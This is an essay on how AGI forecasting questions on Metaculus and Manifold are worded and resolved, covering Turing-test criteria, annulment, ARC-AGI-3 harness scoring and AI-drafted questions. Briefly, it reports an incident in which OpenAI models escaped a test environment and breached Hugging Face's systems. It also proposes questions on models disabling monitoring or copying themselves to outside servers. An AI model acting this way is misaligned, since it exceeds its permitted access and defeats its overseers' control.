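The text avoids some of the weak AGI question's trouble with "reliably", because a single successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the model car. It leaves admins to judge whether the Turing test was well designed. It also gives the author and two chosen experts more power, since they can resolve the question by majority vote without waiting for a dispute.

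Some of these criteria must be newer than the question. The model car is a "circa-2021" kit, and the paper that introduced MMLU came out in September 2020, after forecasting had begun. The earliest forecasters therefore predicted under at least partly different criteria.

Metaculus has also relaxed the MMLU criterion. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* preserves a copy of the question from February 2026, in which only the 90% average remains. A system that averages 92% but scores 70% in one subject would now pass, though it would have failed under the old text. This probably won't affect the resolution date much, since the robot requirement and the two-hour Turing test are likely to be harder to meet.

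As of October 26, 2026, the general AI question was open, with about 1,900 forecasters and a median forecast of November 8, 2030. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

### Barnett's Turing test question

The researcher Matthew Barnett tried to define the terms better in a new question instead of changing an old one. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* opened on Metaculus on July 19, 2022. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that the judges and the human participants are all experts on current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, while the humans do their best to show they are human.

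Barnett also defined a pass as at least half the judges rating the AI more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, the AI passes if half the judges name a human as the most likely impostor. This is generous in that the AI can pass even if judges identify it more often than chance. If ten judges guessed at random among the six participants, fewer than two on average would pick the AI, but under the rule it can still pass when five do. The threshold is at least explicit, so forecasters can take it into account.

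Admins still have to decide whether a test was well designed and free of cheating, but they no longer have to work out what a defunct contest would have required. The question was open in October 2025, with 175 forecasters and a median forecast of May 10, 2029.

Manifold's *AGI When?* refers traders to Barnett's question for possible test criteria and supplies the date for the "Big Clock" on Manifold's AI page. So a forecast of when an AI could pass a demanding Turing test appears on that page as a date for AGI.

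### Annul, clarify or leave open

The weak AGI question's author assumed the Loebner Prize would continue, and a false assumption is a standard ground for annulment. Disputes over the Turing test and the Atari game strengthen the case for annulling the question. However, Metaculus normally looks for a functional equivalent when a source disappears, and the format of the prize's 2018 finals is on record.

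Forecasters would lose few points if the question were annulled, because Metaculus averages scores over a question's scheduled lifetime, which is about 180 years for this one. If the question resolved on September 3, 2027, its median date, it would have been open for 7.6 years, or about 4% of that time. Under the usual rule, a forecast that would earn 100 points over the full lifetime would then earn about four. Such a small reward also gives forecasters little reason to keep their predictions up to date.

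Other questions could be affected more. Metaculus has one on how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, with 357 forecasters and a median of 28.1 months. If the weak AGI question never resolves to a date, there may be no starting point from which to count those months.

Even the prospect of annulment can distort the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a 2026 system met the criteria first and a 60% chance that the first will come later. If admins would annul the question half the time in the disputed 2026 case but never in the later one, the forecaster's best entry for 2026 is 25%, which would make the median too late.

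The Turing test question is the easiest to clarify. Admins could adopt the 2018 format and state how many passes count as reliable, which would mostly add detail to the question. A ruling on Montezuma's Revenge is riskier now that Astra is a candidate. If pauses are allowed and Astra meets the other criteria, the question could resolve to September 2026 or earlier. If pauses aren't allowed, the date will be later. Either ruling will worsen the scores of some people who read the text carefully.

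Forecasters seem to have allowed for a backdated answer. In the copy from October 26, 2026, a quarter of the probability was on dates before September 23, more than a month earlier. That makes sense if an existing system might later turn out to qualify, although some of that probability may come from forecasts that nobody had updated.

If the question stays open, a stronger system may eventually play the game live and fool experts for 25 minutes. That would satisfy both readings of the disputed criteria and show that they can be met. But the question is about the date of the first qualifying system, so admins would still have to decide whether an earlier one had done enough.

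It also leaves a misleading number in circulation. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier and around 2050 in early 2020. The median then started moving later. In December 2024 it was December 11, 2026. By October 2025 it had moved back ten months, to October 17, 2027, although AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI, but they may also have noticed that nobody was making it a priority to run a Loebner-style contest or test a model on a 1984 Atari game.

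Meeting the criteria is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. All four tests are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to carry out a project that takes weeks. Another system could do most office work and never qualify, because it refuses a judge's request or because nobody tests it on the game. Anyone who cites the median forecast as an AGI date ignores both possibilities.

Annulment would stop people from citing the number as a live forecast, but it would also leave forecasts going back to 2020 without an outcome to check them against. Clarifying the Turing test and Atari criteria soon and keeping the question open would probably do less harm. Some forecasters would lose a few points, but readers would know what the date referred to.

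## Writing AI questions that can be resolved

Several problems with the weak AGI question come from details its author could have settled in 2020, such as how long the judges get to question the machine. The best time to settle such details is before forecasting opens, when no one can lose points from a change.

### A drafting procedure

Question writers can start by asking whether a clairvoyant who sees the whole future could say if the criteria were met, a test that Metaculus credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. If the clairvoyant couldn't, the wording is at fault. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as one example that fails.

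A recent incident shows why. In July 2026, it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Even if a clairvoyant had described every step of the break-in beforehand, people could still disagree about whether the models had a new goal or were pursuing the one OpenAI gave them in a way nobody wanted.

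If the question passes, the rest of Metaculus' advice can be followed in order:

1. Define every term that could decide the outcome, with examples. Metaculus tells authors not to worry about being too pedantic.
2. Name a source, and state whether the question is about that source or about the truth behind it. Metaculus assumes the truth unless the author stresses otherwise, but a benchmark score doesn't exist apart from the test that produced it, so AI questions usually need to track the source.
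3. Add a fallback in case the source disappears or changes, instead of leaving admins to find a substitute.
4. Think of outcomes that would almost qualify, and decide them in advance.
5. Give both Yes and No a workable route, for example by stating that the answer is No if no qualifying report appears by the deadline.
6. Estimate how long the resolution will take. Metaculus rejects questions that need more than about 15 minutes of an admin's time, unless they are important enough. Looking up a published score is quick, but judging whether a two-hour Turing test was fair probably isn't.
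7. Reread the title, which shouldn't make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria.

Metaculus also provides a definition of "credible source" that authors can use. It includes information from an authoritative source with specific knowledge of the subject, unless the information's accuracy is significantly disputed. An AI company's announcement of its own model's score could therefore qualify. Authors who want an independent check have to write that into the criteria.

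### Why a benchmark's name is not enough

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's paper, explains that the score for each level is a human baseline number of actions divided by the number the player took, squared. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The maximum score for a level is 115%.

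ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

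There is a reasonable case for each harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages from long conversations. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI considers the changed settings a better guide to real use because its own products use them. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to manage with it.

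A question's author has to specify which harness counts, because press reports may not distinguish between them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* showed that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used two different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%. The Next Web had itself published the mismatched figures, and an admin with 15 minutes to resolve a question could easily make the same mistake.

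Specifying "the official score" wouldn't have helped either. When the benchmark launched, The Decoder reported that the official leaderboard included only results from models tested without custom-built harnesses. ARC Prize now uses the leaderboard to report results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

### A rewritten question

Suppose someone proposes "Will AI master ARC-AGI-3 before 2028?" On the Provider Adapter results, AI arguably did so in September 2026, and the question would be over before it opened. A version that admins could resolve might read:

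> **Will ARC Prize report a score of at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its Standard harness before January 1, 2028?** This question resolves Yes if the ARC Prize Foundation publishes such a score on its website after the question opens and before January 1, 2028 (UTC). Otherwise it resolves No. The score must come from a single run on the Semi-Private set that ARC Prize conducted or verified. Any AI system counts, at any reasoning setting and any cost. The harness must give every company's model the same interface and must not preserve hidden reasoning between requests. "Preview" scores and unverified Community Leaderboard scores do not count. Scores still count if ARC Prize revises the games or the scoring, as long as it still calls the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Later benchmarks in the series do not count. If ARC Prize gives conflicting figures for a run, the figure on its results page counts. A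 score that ARC Prize invalidates before February 1, 2028, does not count. The question resolves No if ARC Prize withdraws the benchmark or stops using this kind of harness before it publishes a qualifying score. Metaculus will annul the question if ARC Prize had already published a qualifying score when the question opened.

The question had to define "master" as a numeric score. The obvious choice, 100%, roughly matches the median efficiency of the people who completed each level, not a perfect score. Since many testers didn't finish, OpenAI estimates that the average one scored 48%. A threshold close to 100% would also let small discrepancies in reported scores decide the question. For example, The Next Web found that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the live version as 99.99%. The 95% threshold is still arbitrary, but it avoids that problem and is well above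 Astra's 62.7%.

The Semi-Private set contains games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished but has to show to companies' models to test them. Requiring this set makes it harder for a company to train on the answers. The harness clause describes what the harness does because ARC Prize could later change what it calls "Standard". Without that clause, a company could also use a harness it built itself. The Next Web reports that with a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

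ARC Prize has already revised the benchmark. It announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that the baseline would move from the second-best human to the median, and that the maximum score for a level would rise from 100% to 115%. Together these changes raised scores by only half a percentage point. ARC Prize has also updated at least 15 of the 25 public games. Accepting such changes exposes forecasters to the risk of a larger revision, but tying the question to the original version would be worse, since ARC Prize might never publish another score for that version.

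The words "any cost" are there because ARC Prize's published results conflict with its rules. Its testing policy limits evaluation runs on the Semi-Private set to $10,000 each, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems below that cost. Yet all twelve Astra results in ARC Prize's own table cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. Without those words, someone could argue that a winning score didn't count because it broke the cost limit.

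Dates need similar care. ARC Prize may publish a score up to 30 days after a model's public release, so a model released in late December 2027 might not get its score until January 2028. The criteria use the score's publication date, so that case would resolve No.

The hardest choice is how to resolve the question if ARC Prize drops the benchmark, which could well happen because it releases a new version roughly every year. Annulment would remove only questions that would otherwise have resolved No, because an earlier Yes would still count. Suppose the true chance of Yes is 30%, and in a fifth of the other cases ARC Prize stops testing early. With annulment, the best forecast would be 35%. Resolving these cases as No keeps the best forecast at 30%, although it then includes the chance that ARC Prize drops the benchmark. The title makes this fairly clear, since it is about what ARC Prize will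 report.

### Questions about claims

Another way to avoid defining AGI is to forecast whether a company will claim to have built it. Metaculus' question "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?" had 121 forecasters and resolved No. But Metaculus' checklist for approving questions advises against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, unless those words are formal or well-defined terms. One of its examples of what to avoid is a question on when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. Public figures under pressure tend to choose vague words, and forecasters then argue about what they meant.

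The same question about Astra would have been much harder to resolve. At a press briefing for its release on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoted a report from The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". But The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he had told journalists Astra qualified.

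An admin could justify either answer from these reports. Stricter criteria might require a written statement on OpenAI's website, in the company's name, that a specific model is AGI. They could exclude personal remarks and phrases such as "the AGI era". They should also set a date for checking the text, because OpenAI took down its Astra launch post, restored it and changed several of its figures.

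A question that resolves on an announcement can be worthwhile if the announcement itself matters, but it is a poor substitute for a question about capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised a 99.9% score, but ARC Prize, which had measured the score, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

### Tight wording and what people care about

Someone who asks whether AI will master ARC-AGI-3 presumably wants to know whether it can learn unfamiliar things as well as people do, but the rewritten question is about whether a nonprofit will publish a certain number. The question could resolve No even if AI became an excellent learner. It could also resolve Yes without being much evidence of how well AI learns in the real world, which ARC Prize acknowledges is more complex and open-ended than its games.

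Metaculus suggests asking several narrow questions rather than loosening the wording, which would bring back the arguments over resolution. For example, it splits "Will the US decline as a world power?" into questions on whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP.

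The question about an AI's own goals could be split the same way. One part might cover whether a developer will report that a model disabled its monitoring during a test, and another whether a model will copy itself to an outside server without being told to. Neither is quite what people mean by an AI having its own goals, but both are easier for an admin to check. Metaculus can put them on one page as a question group and score each separately, so a flaw in one doesn't affect the others.

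This protection is lost if all the questions depend on the same vague term. Metaculus has at least eleven questions beginning "Five years after AGI", on subjects from economic growth to human extinction. If nobody can agree on when AGI arrived, all of them will be hard to resolve.

### Resolution Councils

If Metaculus thinks a question could be among the top 1% on the site in impact, it can leave the decision to a Resolution Council, whose members choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may appoint a replacement.

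A council makes it less likely that years of forecasting will end without a score, and question writers don't have to foresee every borderline case. But forecasters have to predict how the council will rule as well as what will happen. Suppose a question about AGI has a 20% chance of a clear Yes, a 40% chance of a clear No and a 40% chance of a disputed outcome. If admins would annul the disputed cases, the best forecast is 33%. With a council, it could range from 20% to 60%, depending on how the forecaster expects the council to rule.

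This is harder for AI than for most subjects, because many of the people best qualified to judge work for AI companies or have publicly predicted when AGI will arrive. Their idea of AGI may also change over a decade, and forecasters can't know who would replace them. A council could reduce the uncertainty by ruling on some existing cases before forecasting opens. For a question about mastering ARC-AGI-3, it could announce whether Astra's 99.9% would have been enough.

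### AI as author and forecaster

AI can already do much of the drafting. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents with web access 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts as starting points. The agents wrote 14,073 questions. Other agents checked each one for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it, and the researchers kept only questions with top marks on all three. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine of the drafts.

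An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of them by hand and judged that three should be annulled. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimated that about 96% of the questions were usable. They compared this with Metaculus, where about 8% of questions have historically been annulled, which would make about 92% usable.

That isn't strong evidence that the AI wrote better questions. The plausible range for the AI's annulment rate was 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. The paper's main text doesn't explain how the researchers obtained that figure, and the automatic annulments in conditional pairs could inflate it. The AI's questions also had to resolve within about three months, while some on Metaculus run for decades. Other expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the AI's questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The questions were mostly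 about current affairs, and none of the 12 topic groups was about AI, so the study didn't test the system on terms like "AGI".

The researchers also had three Gemini 3 Pro agents resolve the questions, with a Claude Opus 4.5 agent settling disagreements. On the 100 questions the expert checked, the system gave two wrong answers and missed two annulments, for an estimated accuracy of about 95%. It annulled too rarely, and the Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions.

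The system had particular trouble confirming that obscure events had not happened, such as the US government adding at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Even when a question states how it would resolve to No, that outcome can be hard to confirm. With AI help, the human expert still needed an average of 13 minutes per question and up to 55, so some questions would exceed Metaculus' 15-minute limit.

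AI forecasters can also misread a question that seems clear to its author. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four language models 150 questions, first without and then with news excerpts. One question, "Will MATS applications open in March?", was about an academic programme. Without the excerpts, a model interpreted the question correctly and gave the right answer, Yes. The excerpts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and after reading them the model answered No.

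Karkar and Chopra call this "definition drift". They give only this example, so it isn't clear how often it happens. Writing out the programme's full name would probably have prevented it, and would have helped human forecasters too.
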